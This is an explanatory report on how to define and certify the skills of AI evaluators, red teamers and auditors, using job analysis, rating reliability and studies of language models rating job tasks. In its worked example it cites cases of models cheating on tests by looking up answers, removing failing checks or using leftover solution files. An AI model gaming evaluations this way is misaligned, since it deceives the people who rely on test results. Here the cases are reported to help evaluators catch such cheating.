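# Defining and Certifying the Skills of AI Evaluators, Red Teamers and Auditors

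## AI evaluators, red teamers and auditors, and the science of job analysis

AI evaluators, red teamers and third-party auditors check what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, how they fail, and whether the companies that build them follow sound safety practices. Demand for them is growing, but there is no settled view of what they should know. Large AI developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Yet *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed criteria for certifying an AI evaluator and no institution able to do so. Anyone who relies on a safety report therefore has to ask who is competent to judge an AI model and how to recognise that competence.

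Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have researched for decades how to choose and train people for other occupations. The National Academies' *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2017), from a workshop on selecting forensic examiners, records one speaker's point that the field's methods for building and checking tests have served thousands of professions. Those methods start from job analysis, the systematic study of what a job consists of and what it requires of the people who do it.

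### Evaluation, red teaming and auditing

Writers on AI safety use the names of these jobs loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.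 Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. This definition requires a qualified party but leaves open how to recognise one.

An AI evaluator designs, runs or interprets tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this work on unreleased models. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing has found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the results. When a model fails a dangerous task, the evaluator has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to draw it out.

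A red teamer tries to make a system fail or misbehave so that someone can fix the fault. The US military used the term "red team" by the 1960s for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on AI models and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria of success. The published record of one exercise, on Anthropic's early model Claude 1, contains 38,961 attacks. Some participants were short of time and kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful answers there, so a high count of successful attacks did not guarantee broad coverage.

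Feffer and colleagues found that the teams in these exercises varied widely. Some were hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security, healthcare and law, some were crowds of online workers or conference visitors, and some consisted of language models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made red teaming a central part of federal AI policy but did not specify who, apart from developers, should take part.

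A third-party AI auditor is a person or firm outside the developer that judges the developer's models or safety practices against stated criteria. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, audited it from the outside and reported systematic bias against defendants of colour. As this example shows, we can infer little about people's training from the fact that their work is called an audit.

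*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, concludes that most of these "audits" are closer to evaluations. It sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and a judgement about the risks of the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to an established standard, and over half of the documents name no auditor role. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality standard. More than 66% of the AI audits reviewed were concepts or proposals, though, so the figures describe a young research literature better than the work of practising auditors.

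One job can combine more than one of these kinds of work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four practitioners at or around one e-commerce platform. A senior programme manager owns the red-teaming protocols and also reviews whether the organisation's controls are up to date. A compliance lead runs safety tests before release, then tracks the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A research scientist decides which concerns a red team should probe and compares versions of a model. A risk lead judges systems against company policy and grades the severity of failures. These cases show that a job title can be a poor guide to what its holder needs to know, though four people at one platform are too few to show how common such combinations are.

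Overlap between the roles also has a drawback. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible weaknesses. Engineers have good reason to point a red teamer towards the parts of a system they trust least, but less reason to do so for an auditor whose verdict will go to a regulator.

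### From tasks to skills

If job titles are unreliable, a list of required skills has to be based on the work itself. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, treats job analysis as the foundation of every decision about testing and hiring. In OPM's *Job Analysis*, the analyst examines a job's tasks and the competencies they require. The analyst relies on subject-matter experts, such as job holders and supervisors, to list and rate the tasks and to judge which skills each task depends on.

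Brown's *Terms to Remember*, a university glossary, defines a task as a meaningful unit of work done to reach a specific objective. KSAs are the knowledge, skills and abilities that tasks require. A competency is broader. *Job Analysis Tools*, a short guide to OPM's method, describes it as a measurable pattern of knowledge, skills, abilities, behaviours and other characteristics that a person needs to do a job successfully.

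In a hypothetical example, an AI evaluator has the task of estimating how often a model completes a hacking exercise and reporting the uncertainty. This requires knowledge of sampling error, skill in writing code that runs the exercise several hundred times, and the ability to reason from incomplete evidence. An employer might group all of these under the competency "experimental design".

A job analysis is most likely to go wrong when the analyst infers the required knowledge, skills and abilities (KSAs) from the tasks. An observer can watch an evaluator write code but has to infer an ability such as "reasoning from incomplete evidence". Sanchez and Levine (2001) argue in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries* that translating activities into human attributes is what makes job analysis part of psychology, and that people without a background in psychology often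 fail at it.

Many skill lists for AI auditors don't show which tasks require each skill. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to have skills including red teaming, risk analysis, data science, experiments and interviewing, along with knowledge of the setting where people use the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing and domain expertise. Both lists are sensible, but only the first includes interviewing, and only the second includes law and software engineering. Without a record of which tasks need which skills, there is no principled way to choose between them. The lack of such a record also matters for training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural,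 historical, legal or ethical matters, but whether that is a serious weakness depends on what they have to test.

Employers use the results of a job analysis to write hiring tests, identify training needs, set pay grades and appraise performance. If a rejected applicant challenges a test in court, the employer can defend it by showing that it is tied to the tasks of the job. Certification bodies use a similar method, usually called practice analysis. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes its usual form as a survey that asks members of a profession what their work requires, with an emphasis on what affects public health, safety and welfare. Test developers must then decide which of the important skills an examination can measure, and some of the most important may not be measurable that way.

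### Ranking candidates and setting a minimum

Hiring tests and certification examinations can look identical but serve different purposes. An employer with two vacancies and forty applicants needs a test that ranks the applicants. A certifying body sets a minimum and passes everyone who reaches it, with no fixed number of places. Raymond, a specialist in certification examinations, describes their purpose as verifying that candidates have mastered the knowledge, skills and abilities (KSAs) necessary for work in a profession. Licensing works the same way, except that the law usually forbids people to practise without a licence.

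A certificate therefore supports a narrower claim than many buyers assume. Margolis and colleagues point out that scores on licensing and certification examinations are not designed to predict success on the job or to distinguish among people who have passed. A developer that chooses between two certified auditors by comparing their scores would be using the scores for a purpose they were not designed for.

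The distinction between a credential and a hiring test becomes less clear once employers require the credential. In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a New York case, the court treated a licensing test for teachers as effectively an employment test because teachers who lacked certification lost jobs, promotions or full-time posts. Courts could treat a voluntary certificate for AI auditors the same way if developers or governments refused to hire anyone without it. The certificate would then need the kind of evidence that courts expect for a hiring test.

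### How to read a validity correlation

That evidence comes in two main forms. Content validity evidence shows that a test covers what the job requires, and it usually comes from job analysis. For example, if the analysis shows that finding faults is a large part of the job, that supports using a test that asks candidates to find a planted fault in a model, even before anyone has followed up the candidates. Criterion validity is the correlation between scores on a test or rating and a measure of job performance, so someone has to follow candidates into the job and measure how well they do. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes the standard guidance on both, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), and the American Psychological Association has adopted it as an official statement.

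A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the scores carry no information about performance in a straight-line sense, and at 1 they fix it exactly. Published validities mostly fall in between, where intuition is poor. One way to make them concrete is to ask how often a person in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job. If scores and performance are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, the answer is

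probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians.

The formula has a short geometric proof. When scores and performance are both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, performance can be written as r times the score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal term for everything the test does not measure. If each person is plotted as a point, with the score on one axis and the independent term on the other, the cloud of points is circular, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. People in the top half on both score and performance fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing this angle by 2π, the full circle, gives their share of all candidates, and doubling that share gives their proportion among the top half of scorers.

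If 200 candidates take a hiring test and the 100 best scorers get the job, a correlation of .20 between test scores and job performance means that about 56 of those hired will be in the better half of performers among all 200. Random selection would give about 50. With a correlation of .45 the number is about 65, which still leaves 35 in the worse half. Even a correlation of .60, which would be a very good result for a hiring test, gives only about 70.

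These figures hold for a split at the middle, and the proportions change with the pass mark. A certifying body may pass far more or far fewer than half its candidates. The figures also assume that the measure of performance is accurate. Michael Kane, whose account of validity Margolis and colleagues follow, objects that anyone who defends a test by its correlation with another measure must then defend that measure too. Supervisors, for instance, may give higher ratings for confidence or good manners as well as for good work.

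### Three claims

A certificate for AI auditors depends on three claims: that experts agree on the skills the work requires, that people with those skills do the work better, and that a certificate based on those skills identifies good auditors. Evidence for one claim does not establish the other two.

Agreement among raters is the easiest to measure, but it can easily be mistaken for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they examine. They relay a warning that shared networks and similar ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". Ratings from such a group might match closely because its members learned the same things in the same places. Insiders may also have a stake in the result. Margolis and colleagues write that medieval guilds' rules for entering a trade had more to do with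 controlling the profession and its commerce than with competence.

Showing that the listed skills predict performance requires a measure of performance, which is unusually hard to get in AI auditing. An employer can at least count the faults a red teamer finds, but a clean audit report may mean that the model is safe or that the auditor missed something, and it may take years to learn which. The work also changes quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A skill that predicted good work on one generation of models may matter less on the next.

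The claim about certificates can fail even where the other two hold. An examination may show that candidates know the right procedure without showing that they would follow it under a deadline, and when candidates retake an examination until they pass, the number of undeserved passes rises. Certifying a person also does not validate the method that person uses. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between the two, since an evaluator can apply a test exactly as its instructions require and the test may still be unable to support the conclusion.

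The best possible proof would show that people who pass do competent work and that people who fail do not. Margolis and colleagues explain that nobody can obtain this proof in a licensed occupation, because those who fail never practise. Voluntary certification allows the comparison, because uncertified people can still work. For AI auditors, the comparison is therefore possible only while the certificate is optional, which is a reason to plan the study before any law makes it compulsory.

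## How a job analysis turns tasks into required skills

A job analysis for an examination ends with a plan for the test. After experts have rated the tasks, they judge how much each task depends on each item in a list of knowledge, skills and abilities (KSAs). These judgements, called linkage ratings, determine how much of the test covers each KSA.

*Accuracy in job analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 2000) breaks this reasoning into three inferences: that the listed tasks represent the work, that the listed KSAs represent the capacities people use in it, and that the tasks need those KSAs. If the analyst leaves out a task, nobody rates the skills it requires, however carefully they rate everything else.

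### Collecting and rating tasks

A good task statement is concrete. Morgeson and Campion suggest describing what the worker does, how, to whom or what, and why. "Evaluates models" is too vague to rate. "Compares an automated grader's scores with human scores on a sample of answers, to see whether the grader can replace people" is specific enough that raters know whether they have done it.

For AI evaluators, published guidance offers a first draft of the task list. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) arranges its advice in four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for third-party evaluators, and parts of it are almost task statements already. One part covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings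 to draw out what a model can do. As a starting point, NAAIMES advises evaluators to make these adjustments on 70–80% of the test questions and take the reported score from the other 20–30%. An evaluator who tunes and scores on the same questions may settle on prompts that happen to suit those questions, and the score will then overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

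A task list based only on the guidance will miss any task the guidance omits. The NAAIMES document leaves out interpreting results, building new tests, red teaming and most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Analysts therefore also watch people work and interview them, and it helps to ask what they did last week that is missing from the draft list.

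Experts then rate each task, usually for importance, frequency, difficulty or time spent. A frequency scale favours routine work such as launching test runs, while an importance scale may favour a check that an evaluator makes twice a year. The consequences of error are also relevant to safety work, but Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, point out that people often have to guess at these because they have never made the error. Most evaluators, for example, have never seen what happens after they overlook a dangerous ability.

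### A worked example

Suppose a certifying body wants a 100-mark examination for people who test language models. Its analyst settles on five tasks, all of which have some basis in the NAAIMES guidance:

- **Design a test:** define the ability to be measured and choose questions that measure it.
- **Draw out the model's full ability:** vary prompts and settings, using separate questions for tuning and for the final score.
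- **Search for failures:** read transcripts of the test for cheating, refusals and misread instructions.
- **Check grading and statistics:** compare the automated grader with human graders and calculate the uncertainty of the score.
- **Report findings:** state what the test measured, under which settings and with what limits.

The analyst also lists five KSAs: knowledge of measurement (what a test can and cannot show), knowledge of statistics, skill in programming, ability to spot anomalies, and skill in writing. Experts rate each task's importance from 1 to 5. They then rate each linkage between a task and a KSA from 0 (the task does not need the KSA) to 3 (nobody could do the task without it). All the ratings in this example are invented.

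| Task | Importance | Measurement | Statistics | Programming | Spotting anomalies | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a test | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw out full ability | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Search for failures | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Check grading and statistics | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To find a KSA's weight, the analyst multiplies each task's importance by its linkage to that KSA, adds up the results, and divides by the total for all KSAs:

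weight of a KSA = Σ (importance × linkage) for that KSA ÷ Σ (importance × linkage) for all KSAs.

The sum for measurement is 5×3 + 4×1 + 2×0 + 5×1 + 4×1 = 28. The other sums are 24 for statistics, 21 for programming, 10 for spotting anomalies and 17 for writing. They add up to 100, so each sum is also the number of marks for that KSA in the examination.

Now suppose the experts learn more about how models cheat. NAAIMES gives examples: a model may search for the answers online, remove the checks that its code is failing, or find solution files left in the testing environment. Each can produce a high score on a problem the model has not solved. The experts raise the importance of searching for failures from 2 to 5 and change nothing else.

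| KSA | Sum before | Marks before | Sum after | Marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 28 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Statistics | 24 | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| Programming | 21 | 21 | 27 | 23 |
| Spotting anomalies | 10 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| Writing | 17 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 115 | 100 |

Spotting anomalies gains seven marks. Programming gains two, because an evaluator with thousands of transcripts has to write scripts to search them. Measurement, statistics and writing lose marks, although nobody considers them less important than before.

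A single linkage rating can matter even more. In the original table, the experts rated the link between checking the grading and spotting anomalies as 0. That rating is debatable, since an odd pattern in the scores is often the first sign of a faulty grader. If they had rated it 3, the sum for spotting anomalies would be 25 out of 115, or 22 marks.

Analysts often drop tasks whose average importance is low, and the cut-off they choose can also have a large effect. Under the original ratings, a cut-off of 3 would have removed the task of searching for failures and left about 4 marks for spotting anomalies.

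The formula gives more weight to a task that experts link to many KSAs than to an equally important task with few links. That does not happen here because each row of linkages adds up to 5. With real ratings, the analyst can first divide each row by its total. The formula also treats the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is only a convention. For both reasons, it makes sense to treat the marks as a starting point for a committee's discussion.

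In a certification exam, marks in one part can make up for failure in another. If spotting anomalies is worth 10 marks out of 100, a candidate who never notices one could still pass comfortably. A certifying body that considers this skill essential for auditing a model needs to set a separate minimum mark for that part. It also has to choose a suitable format for each part. Written questions may be enough to test statistics, but transcripts with planted faults would better test whether a candidate notices anomalies.

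### Expert judgement and changing work

Task lists work best for visible activities, but much of what a good evaluator does is hard to see, such as deciding that a result looks wrong or that it is time to stop trying new prompts. Psychologists have developed several methods for studying such decisions.

In the critical incident technique, which the American psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954, the analyst asks people to describe real occasions when someone did the job especially well or badly, including what led up to the event, what the person did, and what followed. For example, NAAIMES warns that companies running the same underlying model may serve it in a degraded state, and it advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores. An evaluator might skip this comparison and report a capable model as weak. That incident would give the analyst a specific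 behaviour to test for, which the phrase "check grading and statistics" does not suggest. However, evaluators cannot describe failures that nobody has discovered, and those may be the worst ones in safety testing.

Cognitive task analysis studies the thinking behind a decision. The analyst takes an expert through a real case, or asks the expert to think aloud while working on one, and records what the expert noticed, which explanations came to mind and what ruled them out. NAAIMES already asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, so their records could supply cases for these interviews. The results are far more detailed than a survey's, but the interviews take a long time and usually cover few experts. Experts may also give tidier reasons afterwards than they had at the time.

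Competency modelling starts from broader capacities, such as "experimental judgement", which an organisation often chooses to fit its strategy and may describe at several levels of proficiency. A broad competency can stay relevant when the tools change, which appeals to employers in a field like AI. However, this approach requires a larger inference from the work people do to the competencies they need. Lievens, Sanchez and De Corte (2004), in *Easing the Inferential Leap in Competency Modeling*, studied whether it helps to give raters information about the job's tasks and to use raters who know the job.

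In a future-oriented job analysis, experts rate a job's tasks as they are now, then describe the job as they expect it to be in a few years and rate its tasks again. The differences between the two sets of ratings show where training should change. In the worked example, the rise from 2 to 5 for searching for failures could equally have been a forecast about later models. Forecasts are hard to check because nobody holds the future job yet. A certifying body could reasonably use them to plan courses but examine candidates only on work that already exists. It could also date its task list and repeat the ratings on a fixed schedule.

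### How far experts agree

Nobody appears to have published reliability figures for a job analysis of AI evaluators, so the evidence comes from other occupations. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies of jobs that included aircraft mechanics, police officers and insurance agents. Most of the estimates are of interrater reliability, which measures how closely different people's ratings rise and fall together across a list of items. It ranges from 0, when the ratings are unrelated, to 1, when they rise and fall together perfectly.

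Ratings of specific tasks, such as "cleans teeth using a water-pick", had an average reliability of .77, compared with .61 for general activities, such as "supervising the work of others". This supports writing concrete task statements, and Dierdorff and Wilson suggest that adding some task information to a more general analysis may make it more reliable. However, they did not include ratings of KSAs, and they cite earlier work in which such abstract ratings were less reliable. The .77 average therefore applies to the importance column of the worked example and is little evidence of how reliable the linkages are.

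Dierdorff and Wilson found that people rated tasks most reliably on importance (.77), followed by frequency (.70), time spent (.67) and difficulty (.63). After they adjusted for the number of raters and items, importance still ranked first but time spent fell to last, so asking evaluators how many hours they spend on each task is probably a poor use of a survey.

Comparing types of rater takes more care, because the average of a large panel is steadier than the average of a small one. The Spearman-Brown formula describes the effect. If one person's ratings have reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

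kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .20, the reliability of a panel's average rating is .56 for five members and .86 for 25. A report can therefore give a high reliability for the whole panel even if any two of its members agree only weakly.

Before adjustment, job holders looked more reliable than professional job analysts, at .77 against .63 for tasks, but the studies of job holders had much larger samples. Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula to estimate what panels of equal size would achieve on a list of 100 tasks:

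| Who rates the tasks | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Job holders | .39 | .61 |
| Supervisors, trainers and other senior experts | .49 | .80 |
| Professional job analysts | .76 | .91 |

On these figures, five analysts give more consistent ratings than 25 job holders. That is useful where practitioners are scarce, and Kalkar and colleagues found that AI evaluators are scarce. But the result for analysts is based on only ten estimates, and analysts may agree because they were all trained in job analysis. Someone who has never tested a language model could rate the tasks consistently and still not understand why reading transcripts matters.

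Small panels also weaken the case for rating specific tasks instead of general activities. With five raters and 100 items, ratings of general activities were slightly more reliable than ratings of specific tasks, at .38 against .31, though both figures are low. A certifying body that could find only five evaluators should not expect their average ratings to be very reliable, however carefully it words the tasks.

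Linkage ratings had the largest effect in the worked example but have attracted less research. *Practical Considerations for Conducting Job Analysis Linkage Exercises* describes two studies. In the first, job holders, managers and job analysts rated links between tasks and KSAs, and the analysts agreed with one another most. In the second, agreement improved greatly when raters had a short frame-of-reference training session, which aims to give everyone the same understanding of the ratings.

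That improvement may come from raters learning to use the scale the same way. Before training, one rater may use a 3 for "helpful" while another keeps it for "impossible without", and a short session can resolve this difference. But raters may also be learning the trainer's answers. If the trainer's example is that checking grades requires no eye for anomalies, the whole panel may write 0 in that cell. Practice examples from a different job, such as accounting, would lower this risk.

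### How ratings go wrong

Training can correct misunderstandings of the scale, but raters' motives and limited attention can also make ratings inaccurate. Morgeson and Campion (1997) list 16 possible sources of inaccuracy. The social ones include pressure to conform, loss of motivation and the wish to make a good impression. The cognitive ones include information overload, carelessness, and halo, where a general impression colours every separate rating. Morgeson and Campion expect these to affect the data in six ways, such as shifting the average ratings, blurring the differences between jobs or leaving the description incomplete. Some of the sources would make a survey look better by raising agreement between raters, as when junior staff follow a well-known colleague's lead in a meeting.

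Morgeson and Campion drew most of this from research outside job analysis and offered it as predictions. In 2004, with Delaney-Klinger and two other colleagues, they published *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, the first direct test of one prediction, that people exaggerate what their jobs require in order to look good. They surveyed office clerks at a large American public organisation and analysed 431 replies. Half of the clerks, chosen at random, received a list of tasks such as recording phone messages, and the rest received the same list with "ability to" in front of each item.

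Clerks who saw the items with those two words, as abilities, marked significantly more of them as belonging to their job in 11 of the survey's 12 parts. The average difference was 0.8 items per part, about half a standard deviation. The list also contained 14 fictitious items, including one about checking documents against standards that the organisation did not have. On average, clerks endorsed about two of these when they appeared as abilities and one when they appeared as tasks. The fictitious items are the best evidence of inflation, because any endorsement of them is an error. For the real items, the difference might partly reflect abilities that clerks needed but did not often use, though Morgeson and colleagues worded the instructions to limit this.

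Averaging the ratings, the usual way to summarise a survey, would have hidden the problem. Clerks who added marginal abilities to their job gave them low ratings, which pulled the averages down. In 10 of the 12 parts, the average frequency rating was lower for abilities than for tasks, so an analyst who looked only at averages might have concluded that the clerks were understating how often they used their abilities.

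Morgeson and colleagues also combined the tasks in each part of the job into a one-sentence statement of a broad competency. Clerks rated the competency as more frequent than its tasks' average rating in 8 of the 12 parts, and as more important in 4. The effect was modest, but these competencies were unusually concrete, and statements such as "shows sound judgement about risk" leave more room for exaggeration.

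Another 36 supervisors and 12 job analysts rated the same clerical jobs and did not consistently inflate their ratings. This fits the idea that people exaggerate when rating their own jobs, although a sample of 48 had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

The clerks had little to gain, since they knew the survey would only update information for examinations. AI auditors who help write the first certificate for their profession would have more at stake, since strict requirements can keep competitors out. The organisers of such a survey could include a few fictitious items, such as an invented benchmark or statistical test, and see how many respondents say the job requires them. They could also collect ratings from people who employ auditors or rely on their reports.

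### Language models as drafters and raters

Because experts are scarce and surveys are slow, organisations have begun giving parts of the work to language models. The idea of automating KSA ratings predates today's chatbots. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach to Estimating KSA and Interest* describes an attempt to train a machine to estimate them from job descriptions and task statements. More recently, SIOP's *The Potential of Generative AI in Jumpstarting Content Creation* offers ready-made prompts for extracting tasks from an organisation's documents before the analyst interviews any experts. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the article's first draft, roughly 50–75% of the work, and the article leaves validation to people.

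A model drafting a task list may divide the work more finely than a person would. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a model extracted an average of 12 tasks from each of 200 UK civil service job descriptions, and a human reviewer extracted 8. The longer list might be more complete, or it might only divide the same work into smaller tasks. If a model split "check grading and statistics" into two tasks and experts gave each the same ratings as the original, the formula would count that work twice in the test plan.

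*Scalable Identification and Prioritization of Requisition-Specific Personal Competencies Using Large Language Models* (Li, McNeney and colleagues, 2026) tested a large language model on drafting and ranking together. The study used 140 Amazon job postings for program managers and technical product managers, and kept 34 for the final test. Three industrial-organizational psychologists independently listed up to five special competencies for each posting, then agreed on a final list. The model's first choice was right about 77% of the time for program managers and 75% for technical product managers. On the same measure, the psychologists' agreement with one another was 88% and 79%.

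In 6 of the 8 cases where the model's first choice was wrong, its list didn't include the right competency, mostly because the model had described the skill too broadly or too narrowly. For example, it wrote "Technical Systems" where the psychologists had "ML Systems" (machine learning systems). A certificate for AI evaluators could easily go wrong in the same way, since "programming" and "writing code that runs a model through a test" call for different questions. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. When they replaced it with the earlier Claude 3.7, precision for technical product managers fell by 19 percentage points, so newer models may well do better than Sonnet 4 did.

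Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, had language models rate how much 891 occupations call for each of 21 work styles. The occupations come from the Occupational Information Network, a large American database of jobs. The models' ratings agreed well with those of experts in personality and job analysis and with those of the database's own analysts. But the models relied on information about each occupation that was already in the database. For a new job such as AI red teaming, someone has to collect that information first.

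*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) compared how a language model and human experts rated work tasks on aspects of meaningful work. The model's ratings differed from the experts' by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale (.276 of the scale's range), and the experts differed from one another by about 1.0 point (.255). The model was almost as close to the experts as they were to one another, but a typical gap of a full point is large on this scale. In the worked example, a three-point gap on one task moved seven marks.

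The choice of model also affects the ratings. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, had 14 models score 100 standardised groups of tasks and requirements, and compared the scores with a consensus benchmark. The most accurate model was also the most expensive, and the cheapest ones had 50–100% more error. A list for one occupation contains perhaps a hundred tasks, so a certifying body has little reason to use a cheaper model.

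These results support using a model to draft a long list quickly, and perhaps to supply an extra set of ratings. Human experts should give their own ratings before they see the model's, or they may just follow it. Using a model also raises a question of independence in AI auditing, because auditors examine the companies that build the best models. A certifying body could draft the list with models from several developers and leave the final decisions to people.

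### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

All of these comparisons use human opinion as the standard, so a model can do no better than reproduce what the experts think. The experts may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose each rating combines the true importance of a task, an error that all the raters share, and an error specific to that rater. Averaging over more raters shrinks the individual errors but not the shared one.

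Suppose the truth accounts for 40% of the variation in ratings, shared error for another 40%, and individual error for 20%, and the three are independent. The ratings of any two experts then correlate at .80. As the panel grows, the reliability of its average approaches 1, but the correlation between that average and the truth can never exceed √(.40/.80), or about .71. A constant error is even harder to detect, because if everyone rates every task one point too high, the correlations between raters do not change.

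AI evaluators could share an error because they had similar training. If most of the experts learned the work by running question-and-answer benchmarks, they might all rate searching for failures as unimportant. The survey would then show high agreement, and the examination would give 10 marks to an ability that deserves far more.

People who disagree about which skills a job requires can both be right. Morgeson and Campion stress that people with the same job title may do different work. An evaluator who measures hacking ability and one who measures knowledge of biology should rate the importance of programming differently, and the average of their ratings would describe neither job. Before averaging, an analyst should check whether the ratings differ by speciality. If they do, the field may need more than one certificate.

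It is hard to check whether the ratings are accurate because there is rarely an undisputed description of the job to compare them with. Morgeson and Campion (2000) add that jobs change and that people partly construct them, so there may be no fixed true rating to find. Dierdorff and Wilson had hoped to study validity as well as reliability but found too little data. They suggested that researchers either had not done the studies or had done them, disliked the results and not published them. Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019), in *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity*, propose checking the ratings against evidence from outside the panel, by testing whether the traits that experts rate as important are the ones that predict job performance.

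## Studies of applicants scored against task and skill lists

An employer can score applicants against the list of tasks and of knowledge, skills and abilities (KSAs) that a job analysis produces. The scores predict job performance poorly when they are based on years of experience, or on applicants ticking off tasks or rating their own skills. They predict it better when trained raters judge what applicants have achieved, though the best-known estimate of that advantage is probably too high.

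Most of the evidence comes from American government offices, which wanted a cheap way to rank applications. *The Rating of Experience and Training* (Schneider, 1994) reviews this evidence for people who write civil service examinations. Schneider worked for Pennsylvania's civil service commission, where more than half of the examination programmes developed in the previous five years used some rating of this kind.

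### Four ways to score an applicant

Suppose an AI developer is hiring a red teamer. One applicant, Dana, has a computer science degree, three years in software security and two years of red teaming language models. This example uses four real methods, but Dana and her scores are made up.

The point method gives credit for time and credentials. Dana might get 20 points for her degree, 5 for each year in security and 10 for each year of red teaming, which earns more because it is closer to the job. Her total would be 55, even if she had never found a serious fault.

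In the task method, Dana reads a list of the job's tasks and rates her experience with each one. The scale might be 0 for no experience, 1 for helping someone else, 2 for doing the task herself and 3 for supervising others. She gives herself 3 for writing attack prompts, 2 for attacks spread over a long conversation, 2 for reporting faults, 1 for testing agents that use tools and 0 for testing in languages other than English, for a total of 8 out of 15. Dana scores herself, so the employer has almost nothing to do.

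Under the KSA method, applicants rate their capacities instead of tasks. Dana rates her "knowledge of how safety training changes a model's answers" at 4 out of 5 and states where she acquired it. According to Schneider, credit usually goes to courses, credentials and kinds of work that suggest a person has the KSA, regardless of the quality of that work. Dana also has to infer which abilities her past work required, the same inference that causes trouble in job analysis.

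The behavioural consistency method starts from the behaviours that separate superior workers from everyone else, usually five to ten for each job. Applicants describe their best relevant achievement for each behaviour. In the version that OPM, the US government's personnel agency, describes in *Accomplishment Records*, applicants explain the problem, what they did and what resulted, and usually name someone who can confirm the account. Achievements from volunteer work or hobbies also count, which would help people who learned to attack AI models in their spare time.

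For the behaviour "finds failures that other testers miss", Dana writes about a customer-service model that refused to reveal customers' addresses. She noticed that it included them when she asked it to draft a complaint letter. She tried 40 variations to isolate the cause, then wrote instructions that let engineers reproduce the fault and fix it before release.

Trained raters compare Dana's account with written benchmarks. An applicant might score 1 for reusing known attacks, 3 for adapting an attack and documenting the result, and 5 for discovering a new kind of failure and explaining its cause. One rater gives Dana a 4 and the other a 5. Scoring takes between 2.5 and 12 minutes per applicant in studies that Schneider cites, and OPM expects the whole rating process to take two to six weeks. Applicants also have to do more work, and Schneider notes that many never return the form.

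### How well each method predicts performance

In *Personnel Psychology*, McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988) published a meta-analysis of the available studies. They raised the average correlations to correct for errors in measuring performance and for the narrow range of scores among people hired. Schneider gives their results for all four methods. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of people rated in the top half who would also be in the top half for job performance. By chance alone, it would be 50%.

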